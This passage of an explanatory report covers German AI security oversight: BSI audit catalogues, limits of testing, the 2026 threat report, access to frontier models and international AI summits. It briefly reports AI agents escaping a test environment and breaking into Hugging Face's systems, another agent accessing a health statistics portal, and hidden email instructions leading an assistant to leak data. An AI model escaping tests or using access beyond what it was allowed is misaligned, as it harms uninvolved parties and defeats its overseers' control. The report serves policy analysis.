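To pass the audit, the company has to show that it considered these attacks and acted on its conclusions. The auditor does not have to test the defenses by trying to steal the model. If the company argued convincingly that theft was unlikely and accepted the remaining risk, it could pass with little protection against theft.

| AIC4 criterion | What it requires | Evidence an auditor might request | What a pass leaves open |
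|---|---|---|---|
| SR-02 | Consider AI-specific attacks in risk management | Risk analysis, decisions, proof that safeguards are running | Whether a skilled attacker would succeed |
| DM-02 | Control access to training and input data | List of access rights, log files, removal of former employees | Whether the data is poisoned or was collected lawfully |
| EX-01 and EX-02 | Analyse whether users need explanations and take suitable measures | The analysis, the method chosen, its stated limits | Whether the explanations are true |

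C5 audits come in two types, and AIC4 audits can follow the same pattern. In the simpler type, the auditor judges whether the safeguards are suitable on a given day. In the more demanding type, the auditor also checks whether they worked over several months. Customers should therefore look at the type of report first.

The BSI says that an AIC4 report alone does not mean that a service's robustness, data quality or fairness is good enough for a particular use, and that customers must judge this themselves and bear the remaining risk. The agency does not choose the auditors or read their reports, and there is no AIC4 certificate. The BSI considers bias only where it affects information security, because it has no mandate to assess whether a service treats people fairly in an ethical sense.

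The audit firm KPMG writes that providers can use the AIC4 catalogue to demonstrate security, robustness and governance in line with the AI Act. An AIC4 report may well contain useful evidence for this. But AIC4 is not a harmonised European standard, so it does not give a company the legal presumption that its system complies, and a market surveillance authority does not have to accept the report.

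The BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is also old. It predates ChatGPT by almost two years, and the BSI wrote it with conventional machine learning in mind, such as software that classifies images or text. The agency has decided not to update it while international work on test criteria is still changing quickly, although it still promises regular revisions in its general overview of AI. C5, the catalogue that AIC4 extends, received a new edition in April 2026, as Computer Weekly's *BSI C3A* reports, so AIC4 is now behind it.

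In July 2026 the BSI presented a draft of a broader framework called A5, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture. It is for everyone who provides, operates or oversees AI systems, not just cloud companies, according to *A5* (2026), a notice from the IT security company usd AG. The first criteria form a basic module for any technology and any use. The audit method follows C5 and the international standard ISAE 3000, which auditors use for matters other than past financial accounts. The BSI took comments until 31 August and had apparently not issued a final version by early October.

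### Documents and behaviour

Critics doubt that audits of this kind reveal how a large model behaves. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that one-time document audits cannot keep up with AI agents, whose behaviour varies from one run to the next, and propose continuous checks instead. Some of the best evidence for this criticism comes from the BSI, which calls it an open question how far anyone can audit a model's robustness or explainability.

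The BSI is also sceptical of a popular approach in which software calculates an explanation after a model has made a decision, for example by highlighting the part of a photograph that influenced it most. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, a white paper the agency published in 2025, describes problems with such explanations and the limits they place on official assessments. The agency intended it as a warning to experts on committees working out how to apply the AI Act. If a provider can choose or influence the explanation, an inspector cannot treat it as independent evidence.

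The alternative is to test the system itself. Since mid-2019, the BSI has worked with the TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, on requirements for AI in transport. This work includes the BSI's traffic sign tests. In another project, the BSI worked with the car parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜVIT on automated driving. B2B Cyber Security quotes the project manager, Arndt von Twickel, as saying that the necessary information, methods and practical tools were not sufficiently available.

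Tests also have limits. If a system correctly reads 3,000 randomly chosen signs, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a car that passes 500 signs a day could still misread one every two days. The calculation also applies only to signs like those in the test. An attacker looks for the one sticker that makes the system misread a sign, so a low error rate on randomly chosen signs is weak evidence of security.

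The BSI has itself used AI to attack encryption. In the CHES Challenge, held at an international conference on cryptographic hardware, teams compete to recover secret keys from physical measurements of a device, such as its power consumption. According to the BSI, its team used AI methods to take first place in two disciplines in 2018 and to win overall in 2020. These contests tested encryption, not the security of AI systems, but they gave a clearer result than a document check does, because a team either recovered the key or did not.

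In the benefits office, the criticism applies much more to the language model than to the software that controls its access to case files. Because that software is ordinary, an auditor can use documents and a quick trial to establish with near certainty whether the assistant can open a second case file. The auditor can only estimate how often the model follows a hidden instruction, and would have to send it many test emails to do so. If the provider replaced the model with a new version the next day, the estimate might no longer be valid.

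So the critics are right about the model but less so about the system around it, where an operator can do most to limit the damage. A sensible audit would check access rights on paper and in practice, and repeat the same attack tests whenever the model changes. The finance catalogue partly does this by combining questions about processes with technical tests. Stephan Neumann, who leads usd AG's security testers, praises this combination in the company's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, though the company sells such tests.

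A5 could have the same weakness as AIC4, since it uses the same audit method and its first module has to fit every kind of AI. Criteria that apply to both a chess program and a chatbot can hardly specify a test for hidden instructions. Later modules for particular technologies could specify one, and they will probably matter more than the basic module. AISI Deutschland is now responsible for testing the most advanced models themselves.

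### From advice to European standards

Much of what the BSI recommends can only become a common rule in Europe through harmonised standards, which spare companies from proving every point to an inspector. The BSI contributes its expertise to the German standards institute DIN, the European telecommunications standards body ETSI and the United Nations agency ITU, among others. It also wants AIC4 to feed into this international work.

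It is hard to tell how much of the BSI's thinking reaches the final standards, because they do not record who proposed which clause. One sign of influence is that *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* (Meyer-Vitali, 2025) lists AIC4 among the important sources for testing AI, alongside a test catalogue by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and DIN's standardisation roadmap.

ETSI already has a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, but the European committee working on standards for the AI Act is still consulting on others. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on human oversight, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Committees must then address the comments and vote, so companies with high-risk systems may have little time to apply the final text before December 2027. The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur face the same difficulty in writing their joint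 instructions for inspectors.

The BSI also discusses test methods with people who may use them. It organises a yearly workshop series for international experts with the TÜV association and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, a research institute in Berlin. The experts assess how far auditors can already examine AI in fields where mistakes or attacks are dangerous, and use their findings to set research priorities. The organisers and speakers summarised the results in two white papers, both called *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, in 2021 and 2022.

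The TÜV companies have long experience of testing cars, lifts and industrial plants. They also have a commercial interest in strict requirements because they sell the tests. From 2027 they will offer a joint certification programme for AI, according to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. Customers can choose a basic quality and safety check for systems that are not high-risk, an assessment of risks in actual use, including a site visit, or a further module called AI Assurance. The Baden-Württemberg police took part in the pilot.

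In a survey for the TÜV association, 73 per cent of respondents considered voluntary AI certificates from independent bodies important. About 55 per cent thought independent testing organisations were best able to judge whether AI was safe, compared with 6 per cent who chose the manufacturers. In a voluntary programme, however, the manufacturer still decides whether to apply and which modules to pay for, so a company that expects its product to fail can choose not to apply.

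## Assessing threats from advanced AI

Besides advising on individual systems, the BSI assesses how AI affects Germany's security as a whole, and publishes this assessment in its annual report on the state of IT security. BSI President Claudia Plattner and Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt presented the latest report on 19 November 2026. In it, the BSI raised its threat rating from "tense" to "tense to critical".

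Plattner had already described the situation as tense to critical in her foreword to the BSI's 2023 report, so the new rating is a return to an earlier level. The broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026), however, reported that the BSI had used the rating for the first time.

### Less time to repair software

The BSI found that AI based on large language models automatically locates vulnerabilities (software mistakes that let attackers break in), writes code to exploit them and links several of them into new routes of attack, according to krone.at's *IT-Sicherheitslage ist „angespannt bis kritisch“*. ZDFheute's *BSI sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI* reports that criminals and states can therefore attack in greater numbers and faster than ever before. International tensions also led the BSI to raise its threat rating, as Presse Augsburg's *BSI-Bericht* notes.

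The report covers July 2025 to June 2026. In that period, an average of 160 new vulnerabilities became known every day, 35 per cent more than the year before. The average time until somebody first exploited a vulnerability fell from 53 days to 25, and to eight days in the second quarter of 2026.

Eight days may be too short for a firm like the Hamburg logistics company. If it installed updates once every 30 days and attackers always struck exactly eight days after a vulnerability and its update became public, about 73 per cent of the vulnerabilities would still be open when the attack came. The share would fall to about 17 per cent if attackers took 25 days, and to zero if they took 53. Weekly updates would be enough if attackers took eight days, but Dobrindt said that they sometimes needed only a few hours.

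The eight-day figure may exaggerate the change. Berliner Zeitung's *BSI-Warnung* compares this quarterly figure with the previous year's full-year average of 53 days. If the BSI groups vulnerabilities by the date they became known, the average for the newest ones is also too low because it leaves out later attacks. For example, statistics that end in June can't include a December attack on a vulnerability from June. This bias affects the yearly figure much less, and a fall from 53 to 25 days is still large.

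### Counted cases and expert judgement

The BSI has also introduced the BSI Cyber Index, a single number for the threat. It combines the attack surface (everything that attackers could target), the level of threat and the actual damage, according to dpa-AFX in *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*. With 2024 set at 100, the index averaged 170 points in the reporting period, 50 per cent more than in the previous one, and reached 238 in the second quarter of 2026.

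Much of this rise came from the attack surface, which grew by 117 per cent because of connected household devices as well as AI. The number of attacks rose by 48 per cent. If the three parts of the index had equal weight and started from about the same level, a rough calculation suggests that damage fell by about 15 per cent. The figures for ransomware, which locks victims' data until they pay, are consistent with this. Reports to the police rose by 10 per cent, while total ransom payments fell by 8 per cent. A higher index may therefore mean that Germany has more devices to attack, even if attackers do no more damage than before.

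| Finding in the 2026 report | Basis | What it can show about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 160 new vulnerabilities a day, up 35% | Count of published vulnerabilities | Somebody finds more of them, perhaps with AI, but the finder may be a defender |
| 25 days until first exploitation, down from 53 | Known cases of exploitation | Attackers are faster, which fits the use of AI but does not prove it |
| About 75,400 infected systems a day, up 89% | Count of systems reported to internet providers | Very little, since some devices leave the factory with malicious software |
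| Small and medium-sized firms filed 90% of ransomware reports | Police reports | Who suffers, but not how the attackers worked |
| 90% of small and medium-sized firms consider their security good or very good | Survey | How safe firms feel |
| Participants in a BSI risk check met 55% of minimum requirements | Inspection by questionnaire | How easy it is to attack them, with or without AI |
| AI finds vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them | Expert assessment of what the technology can do | A direct link to AI, but no number of attacks |
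| Autonomous AI agents will attack more often | Forecast | What the BSI expects |

The BSI has good evidence that attacks have become faster, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause. The day before Plattner presented the report, the Bundestag's *KI-Einsatz bei Cyberangriffen nur eingeschränkt nachweisbar* (2026) summarised a government answer to a parliamentary question. The government could not prove any direct use of generative AI in security incidents at federal bodies, but assumed that attackers already used it to support their work.

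The two statements are consistent. A victim normally sees only the attacker's code, which looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The company that runs the model may have a record of the attacker's questions, so American AI developers often hold the best evidence. Still, the use of AI can sometimes be proved. On the day of the BSI's presentation, the European Commission confirmed that an attacker had used AI against it.

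Police statistics are of little help in assessing threats from advanced AI. The *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the yearly report of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), draws on recorded offences against the internet and IT systems, and breaking into a computer is the same offence whether or not the attacker used AI.

The BSI's conclusion is still reasonable, because experts have seen models find and exploit vulnerabilities, and attackers have good reason to use such models. But nobody can say how much of the 48 per cent increase in attacks is due to AI. Some attackers do not need AI. Markus Beckedahl, a digital rights campaigner, told ZDFheute that many devices come with default passwords such as "12345". Plattner said poorly protected access had apparently also contributed to recent attacks on supermarket refrigeration systems.

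Outsiders could weigh the evidence more easily if the BSI explained how it collected the data for each figure. Members of the Bundestag had already criticized the BSI for publishing the 2025 report only as a website, with a seven-page handout of selected statistics instead of a complete document (Bundestag, 2025).

### What firms suspect

In October 2026 the BSI and the TÜV association published a survey of more than 500 German firms with at least 20 employees. Seventeen per cent reported a cyberattack or attempted fraud in the previous 12 months in which AI played or may have played a part. Of all firms surveyed, 4 per cent reported only confirmed incidents, 11 per cent only suspected ones and 2 per cent both.

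In a sample of 500, this would mean 85 firms, of which 30 had at least one confirmed incident. If the sample was random, the true share of firms with a confirmed incident is probably between 4 and 8 per cent. Of the 85 firms, 90 per cent reported convincing phishing emails, 40 per cent reported automated scripts that search for weaknesses and adapt as they go, and 11 per cent reported deepfakes, such as an imitation of the boss's voice. The deepfake figure represents only about nine firms, too few to say much about the economy as a whole.

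Dirk Stenkamp, president of the TÜV association, said that employees could often hardly tell whether a person or an AI had written an email. He concluded that there might be many more AI attacks than firms had reported. But if employees cannot recognise AI, human fraudsters may also have written some of the emails that firms suspected were AI-generated. The survey therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of AI attacks.

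The survey shows that more than one firm in ten suspects AI was used in an attack but cannot confirm it. If the BSI asked the same question every year, changes in the answers would be informative, although news about AI could make firms more suspicious even if attacks stayed the same.

Other surveys have the same difficulty. *Studienbericht Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, is based on a representative survey of 1,003 firms with at least ten employees about data theft, espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks. In August Bitkom (2026) reported that 96 per cent of firms had suffered data theft, espionage or sabotage, or suspected it. Although this total barely changed from the year before, the share of firms that were certain fell from 87 to 67 per cent and, by subtraction, the share with only a suspicion grew from about 10 to 29 per cent.

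The BSI survey is more reliable on what firms have done to prepare, because a firm usually knows whether it has a written procedure. Among firms that use AI or plan to, only 11 per cent have procedures for security incidents involving AI. 43 per cent rely on their general procedures with no additions for AI, 20 per cent are working on rules and 25 per cent have none. General procedures may be enough for a phishing email, since the response is the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. They are less likely to help if a firm's own AI assistant follows a hidden instruction and sends out customer data.

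The TÜV association's commercial interest in testing is no reason to doubt the figures, but it may have influenced which questions the survey asked.

### From the rating to action

The rating is not binding. The BSI uses it mainly to persuade firms and politicians, and has stronger instruments for particular groups.

The BSI tells internet providers every day which systems are infected so they can warn their customers. It is also building a central protection system called the Cyberdome to keep up with faster attackers. Since December 2025, stricter security duties have applied to many German firms under NIS-2, an EU cybersecurity directive. The BSI wants to help firms before it punishes them, but Plattner said it had already begun proceedings for fines as part of its supervision of critical infrastructure, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen*.

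In the same early December interview with Handelsblatt, Plattner said Germany was insufficiently prepared for AI-driven attacks. Many organisations had not even divided their networks into separate areas or installed available updates. These measures work against both human and AI attackers, so firms can adopt them without knowing how many attacks involve AI.

The government also wants new powers. *Mehr Cyberabwehr, mehr Eingriffe* (Fiedler 2026) describes a May 2026 bill that would let the BSI, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police detect attacks earlier and intervene in them more actively. Bitkom supported the aim but warned of far-reaching intrusions, bureaucracy and risks for companies. A new power to intervene in other people's computers needs a stronger justification than installing an update, which does little harm even if the threat turns out to be smaller than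 expected. The quality of the evidence therefore matters more here.

### Mythos and the problem of access

In spring 2026 Anthropic drew attention with Claude Mythos, a model that found software vulnerabilities, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades. German officials could not check for themselves how dangerous this was. The federal government at first had no access to the model, and the BSI would say only that it was in contact with Anthropic, as dpa-AFX reported in *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. That June, the association Bitkom complained in its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models could do. Mythos also contributed to the decision to create AISI Deutschland.

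Access then became a matter of foreign policy. In June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic blocked access the next day. Asked about this, Dobrindt said that countries that could not help shape new technology might soon be among the victims, Newswav's *Minister* reports. In July, after a meeting of the National Security Council, a spokesman for the BMDS called access to especially powerful models a basic strategic factor. He said that European firms and security authorities had to be able to rely on it, according to the dts news agency's *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle*.

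The Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) records a question that members put to the government on 20 October about Mythos and its ability to find vulnerabilities quickly. A week later, mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* summarised two government answers on AI. The BSI was exchanging information with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet run its own tests. It expected AI to increase the threat from cyberattacks and to leave operators less time to secure their systems.

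About half a year after Mythos drew attention, the BSI still depended on others for information about the model. If Anthropic reports a vulnerability in a widely used program, the BSI can warn German hospitals without having tested anything. But it cannot check whether the developer has left something out, or how well the model attacks software that only German authorities use, such as tax software, which a foreign institute would have little reason to test.

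According to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), the government saw a need for more research and was expanding its ability to evaluate advanced models independently. It did not plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, citing its continuous monitoring and existing European rules. The BSI's yearly report therefore remains the main public account of these risks, although it covers only IT security and omits, for example, the use of AI for weapons research.

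In December the BSI also had to assess an announcement by the US National Security Agency that unspecified discoveries by leading AI firms seriously threatened the cryptography that protects confidential information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies urged businesses to adopt advanced encryption quickly, according to TVN24's *Firmy mogą nie nadążyć. Niemiecki urząd alarmuje w sprawie AI*. Plattner said there was so far no reliable evidence that anyone had weakened standard encryption in practice, as 24 Chasa's *Германия не е подготвена за кибератаки с изкуствен интелект* reports. She was more worried about the growing number of attacks, which could force security teams to deal with several at once.

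Her caution was sensible, because outside experts cannot assess a discovery without knowing what it is. Because the BSI has no access, it may be among the last to see proof if the discoveries are real.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cyber incident and promised stronger safeguards.

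The government reacted on 22 July, when a BMDS spokesman said that AI models were becoming much more capable and that this was massively changing the threat, according to Deutschlandfunk's *OpenAI-Vorfall* (2026). The deputy government spokesman, Meyer, added that Germany needed expertise as well as regulation, and that the government wanted to help European developers build their own successful models. Exactly a year earlier, the government had answered an AfD question about this danger in the Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025). The AfD had argued that experiments already showed the risks of AI systems that act on their own.

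The government told the Bundestag in October that the BSI had examined the incident. The BSI has apparently not published detailed findings. It is also unclear how much the agency could find out by itself, since the developer and the victim had the important records and neither is a German company.

The incident did not fit the BSI's earlier categories well. In a talk in November 2025, Martin Pasbrig, from the BSI's statistics unit, listed attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI and quantum-computer attacks on encryption as future threats. At Hugging Face, nobody had attacked the AI, and no criminal had told it to attack anyone. A year later, Plattner described autonomous agents as the next stage of the threat, and the situation report mentions agents that escaped from tests and attacked uninvolved parties. These attacks took place after the reporting period, so they cannot explain the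 rise in the report's yearly figures.

The German debate continued after another OpenAI agent accessed a government statistics portal connected with Australia's health system. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger called the incident "very worrying", according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*.

### Plattner's demands

In October Plattner told Der Spiegel that the leading AI developers, in the United States and in China, were not taking security seriously enough. Presse Augsburg summarises three demands:

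- An agent should be identifiable. Others should be able to tell what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it is allowed to do.
- Developers should prevent uncontrolled attacks by their systems and otherwise answer for the consequences, which could include legal liability.
- A public body should check whether developers follow the rules, because voluntary promises are not enough.

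Identification could work like a digital passport. An AI agent logging in to a hospital's server, for example, would present an electronically signed certificate naming its owner and its permitted tasks. The server would reject the agent if the certificate did not cover access to patient records. After an incident, the hospital would also know which owner to contact.

Criminals would not give their agents accurate certificates. The hospital could refuse every agent without one, but a criminal's agent could pretend to be a person. Identification would therefore help most with accidents caused by law-abiding companies, such as the Hugging Face accident. Even then, it would help only if an agent could not discard its certificate when it escaped from a test.

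Liability is probably the most promising demand, because it gives developers a reason to be careful even when no official understands their tests. Under ordinary German law, a victim must normally prove that the developer was at fault, which is difficult when the developer has all the records. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and do not require proof of fault. But they compensate only private individuals, so a company could not rely on them if an AI agent damaged its servers.

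The EU's AI Office already supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, which is part of the case against new rules. An additional German authority could duplicate its work with fewer staff. However, the AI Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to tests that an American company runs before releasing a model.

Critics of regulation also worry that it would put European companies at a disadvantage. In a Bundestag debate on 25 September, Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary at the BMDS, said the focus should be on making it easier to found AI companies and that safety standards had to be global. A German rule would bind a start-up in Kassel more effectively than a laboratory in San Francisco, and the start-up would have less money for lawyers. The Green leader Franziska Brantner wanted liability rules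 and supervisors who could deal with the companies as equals, but she also warned that a country without the technology would remain dependent on others.

Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democrat, went further than Plattner and called for slower development of new models. He expected AI to do most AI development within two years. Germany could hardly enforce such a slowdown alone, since the most advanced developers are elsewhere.

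The objection about start-ups is strongest against a duty that applies to every developer. Plattner's criticism concerned the large providers, and a rule limited to those whose models can carry out serious cyberattacks without human help would cover few start-ups. The government would still need a way to find out which models can do this, and by late October the BSI had not been able to test even the best-known one.

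## Representing Germany at the international AI summits

Because the leading AI developers are abroad, Germany also has to work with other governments. Since November 2023, governments have discussed advanced AI at international summits, first in the United Kingdom and then in South Korea, France and India. The summits produce non-binding declarations. At the South Korean summit, Germany signed a plan for cooperation between national AI safety institutes, two years before it decided to create its own.

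### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Digital ministers from 28 countries met researchers, companies and civil society groups on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second. Vice-Chancellor and Economics Minister Robert Habeck took the Chancellor's place at the leaders' meeting. Digital Minister Volker Wissing attended on the first day, and a senior official from his ministry stood in for him on the second.

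In January 2024, the government gave the Bundestag the details in *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, its answer to a question from the AfD. The delegation had four members on the first day and 12 on the second, all of them from the government. The labour and research ministries did not take part because, the government said, the summit was not mainly about their subjects. Wissing talked to Nick Clegg of Meta about the AI Act and other rules, and to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about international AI governance. They did not agree on any joint measures.

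Germany joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as did the United States and China. The declaration names risks such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or in biotechnology. It also calls for suitable safety tests and for more expertise in public bodies to carry them out.

The EU collected its member states' positions on this text and negotiated with other countries on their behalf, so German officials did not negotiate directly with countries outside the EU. The minutes of the Bundestag's digital committee, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), record this account from Daniela Kluckert, a parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry. Germany had no bilateral talks with China at the summit.

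The German ministers mainly wanted the summit to pay more attention to the benefits of AI. Officials worked towards this beforehand, and the ministers' programme on the second day included a session on opportunities, where Germany emphasised health care. Habeck asked for the summary of the leaders' meeting to mention opportunities at the start. In a dpa report on Meta.mk, he called AI primarily an opportunity and said that EU rules were not meant to restrict the technology itself. He also raised the question of open-source models, which anyone can inspect but attackers can also alter.

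Some civil society groups complained that the summit focused on distant dangers at the expense of present ones. Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, partly agreed, telling the committee that the focus on frontier models was important but that governments also had to watch the effects of AI already in use.

*Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair on cooperation between governments and developers, also lists Germany among ten countries, alongside the EU and ten AI companies. The AfD, citing press reports, wrote in its question that the German government had wanted compulsory tests but did not get them. The government did not respond to this point. If the reports were right, Germany asked for stricter testing than the summit would accept, as well as a more positive tone.

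The government considered the summit a success. It had wanted to compare ways of controlling risks and agree on some first common approaches, and it said the declaration had achieved this. This goal was easy to meet because the participating countries had agreed on the text before the summit began. Irene Bertschek of ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, thought the declaration was about as concrete as anyone could expect from so many different countries.

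### An expert for the safety report

Participants at the summit planned an international panel of experts on advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By mid-November 2023, the German government had nominated Antonio Krüger to the panel. Krüger heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit partnership of public bodies and companies.

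The panel contributed to what is now called the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025. Krüger was the German government's appointee among the 96 experts involved, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

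Krüger called the report a good and comprehensive survey. He saw the greatest danger in faulty systems that become part of everyday life and gradually influence society. The report also covers malicious use and a possible loss of human control, which it treats as controversial. Krüger recommended making AI more reliable by combining systems that learn from data with formal knowledge about the world. He also wanted Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology and not rely on regulation alone.

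Krüger's proposals would also bring more money to research institutes like his own, though that does not make the proposals wrong. His role gave Germany a say in how the report presented the evidence, but the report's experts review existing research, so the government did not gain staff who could test a model.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders met online on the first day, and South Korea invited the heads of all the G7 governments, including Germany's (Michigan Public, 2024). State Secretary Stefan Schnorr of the digital ministry represented Germany at the ministers' session the next day. He also met his Japanese counterpart, according to the Japanese ministry's *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024).

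The South Korean organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and wanted to discuss the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Germany had asked for much the same at Bletchley, though it is unclear whether its request influenced the organisers.

Germany supported three texts in Seoul. It adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) with nine other countries and the EU, and the same group supported its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The third text was the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database. More than 20 countries supported it. China did not, although it is on the official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

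The EU again prepared a common position, this time in a hurry. The Commission presented drafts of all three texts to the member states on 8 May, asked for written comments, and submitted revised versions on 13 May. The Council, where the member states' governments decide, was due to approve them on 21 May, the day the summit opened. Germany could therefore influence the drafts both through the EU and as a participant in its own right. But the Council note that describes this procedure, Rat der Europäischen Union's *I/A-Punkt-Vermerk* (2024), does not record which government asked for which change.

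### What the signatories undertook

The Statement of Intent does not require anyone to found an institute. On this subject, it only commends "the collective work to create or expand public and/or government-backed institutions" whose work includes research, testing and guidance, and gives AI safety institutes as an example.

The declaration goes slightly further. Its signatories support one another's efforts to set up or enlarge AI safety institutes, research programmes or other suitable bodies, including supervisory authorities. They also want to help these bodies cooperate and form networks. A research programme or a regulator could satisfy this wording, so Germany could have pointed to the BSI's work on AI or to the supervisor it had to appoint under the AI Act.

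Most of the Statement of Intent concerns scientific cooperation. The signatories intend to make their test methods compatible, and list steps they "may" take:

- share information about what models can do, where their limits lie and what risks they pose
- monitor harm and safety incidents
- exchange tests and data or develop them together
- set up shared technical resources for research

If the British institute discovered that a new model could break into software used by German hospitals, the Statement of Intent would encourage it to tell the German authorities but would not oblige it to. The developer's confidentiality terms might also prevent it from doing so.

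None of this is legally binding. The Council of the European Union treated all three Seoul texts as non-binding. The Statement of Intent sets out intentions and ambitions rather than treaty duties, and it has no deadline, budget or penalty. Germany therefore did not break any commitment by waiting until June 2026 to decide on an institute.

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) says that the June decision implements a commitment Germany made in Seoul to support the development of such institutes and networks between them. This describes the political connection fairly, but it could give readers the impression that Germany had promised to found an institute. The wording about support and networks comes from the Seoul declaration, which leaves each country free to choose a different kind of body.

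The signatories of the Statement of Intent base their cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Reciprocity put a country without an institute at a practical disadvantage, because an authority that tests advanced models can offer its results in return for those of others. Germany had the BSI's methods for testing conventional machine learning, such as software that reads traffic signs, but much less to offer on the most capable models.

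### Paris, New Delhi and the next summit

France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Germany signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did France, India and China. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

The American and British refusal to sign the statement was a setback for hopes that the summits would lead to common safety rules. Most of the leading developers are American, and the United Kingdom had started the summit series and had the best-known safety institute. Germany signed, as did France and most other EU members, but the statement could have little influence on American companies when their own government had rejected it. Technical cooperation between institutes became more useful by comparison, since governments can compare test results even when they disagree about regulation.

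India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The name reflects how the subject had broadened since the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Germany had wanted a broader agenda from the beginning, but a summit with topics ranging from economic growth to the environment leaves less time for discussing how to test dangerous models. Germany still had no institute, and the National Security Council decided to create one about four months later.

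Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, the first that Germany can attend with an institute of its own. The AfD asked in 2023 whether Germany would host a summit, and Kluckert said this was conceivable but that the government had no specific plans.

| Text | Who supported it | What it says about testing or institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Germany, the United States, China and others, with the EU | Calls for safety tests and expertise in public bodies |
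| Chair's statement on safety testing, 2023 | Ten countries, including Germany, the EU and ten AI companies | Stresses cooperation between governments and developers |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Ten countries, including Germany, and the EU | Supports efforts to create institutes or other suitable bodies |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | Proposes shared tests and a network |
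| Paris statement, 2025 | Germany, France, India, China and others, but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Concentrates on inclusive and sustainable AI |

### The network of institutes

The signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent expressed only a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", although the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that the statement established an international network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

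Germany and Italy had supported the plan in Seoul but were not founding members in their own right. Kenya was a founding member, although it had not signed the Statement of Intent.

Until 2026 Germany was represented in the network only through the EU. The Commission's AI Office, which has a unit for AI safety, takes part for the whole Union. Germany thus shares in the work indirectly, but its officials gain little practical experience from it. For example, if the members jointly tested whether a model gives dangerous answers more often in some languages than in others, the AI Office could contribute for the EU. The BSI would learn the results, but its staff would not necessarily learn how to run the test.

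The BSI also built its own contacts by taking part in an international meeting on common standards for AI safety in Seoul in December 2025 (DPA, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026). It could contribute its experience with test criteria and audits, but attending the meeting did not make Germany a member of the network.

AISI Deutschland is meant to take part more directly. Germany's joint statements with the United Kingdom and with France indicate that the institute is to join the network, according to Pralle and colleagues. They also report that, according to a BMDS spokesperson, exchanges with the AI Office and partner institutes, including the British and French ones, were already under way in early August 2026. At that time, the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur were still doing the preparatory work, and the government had not yet formally announced the institute.

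By the autumn, AISI Deutschland had apparently not announced joining the network. The joint statements are declarations of intent, and Germany can exchange information with Britain and France without being a member. Germany's EU membership does not prevent it from joining, since France and the EU both belong to the network.

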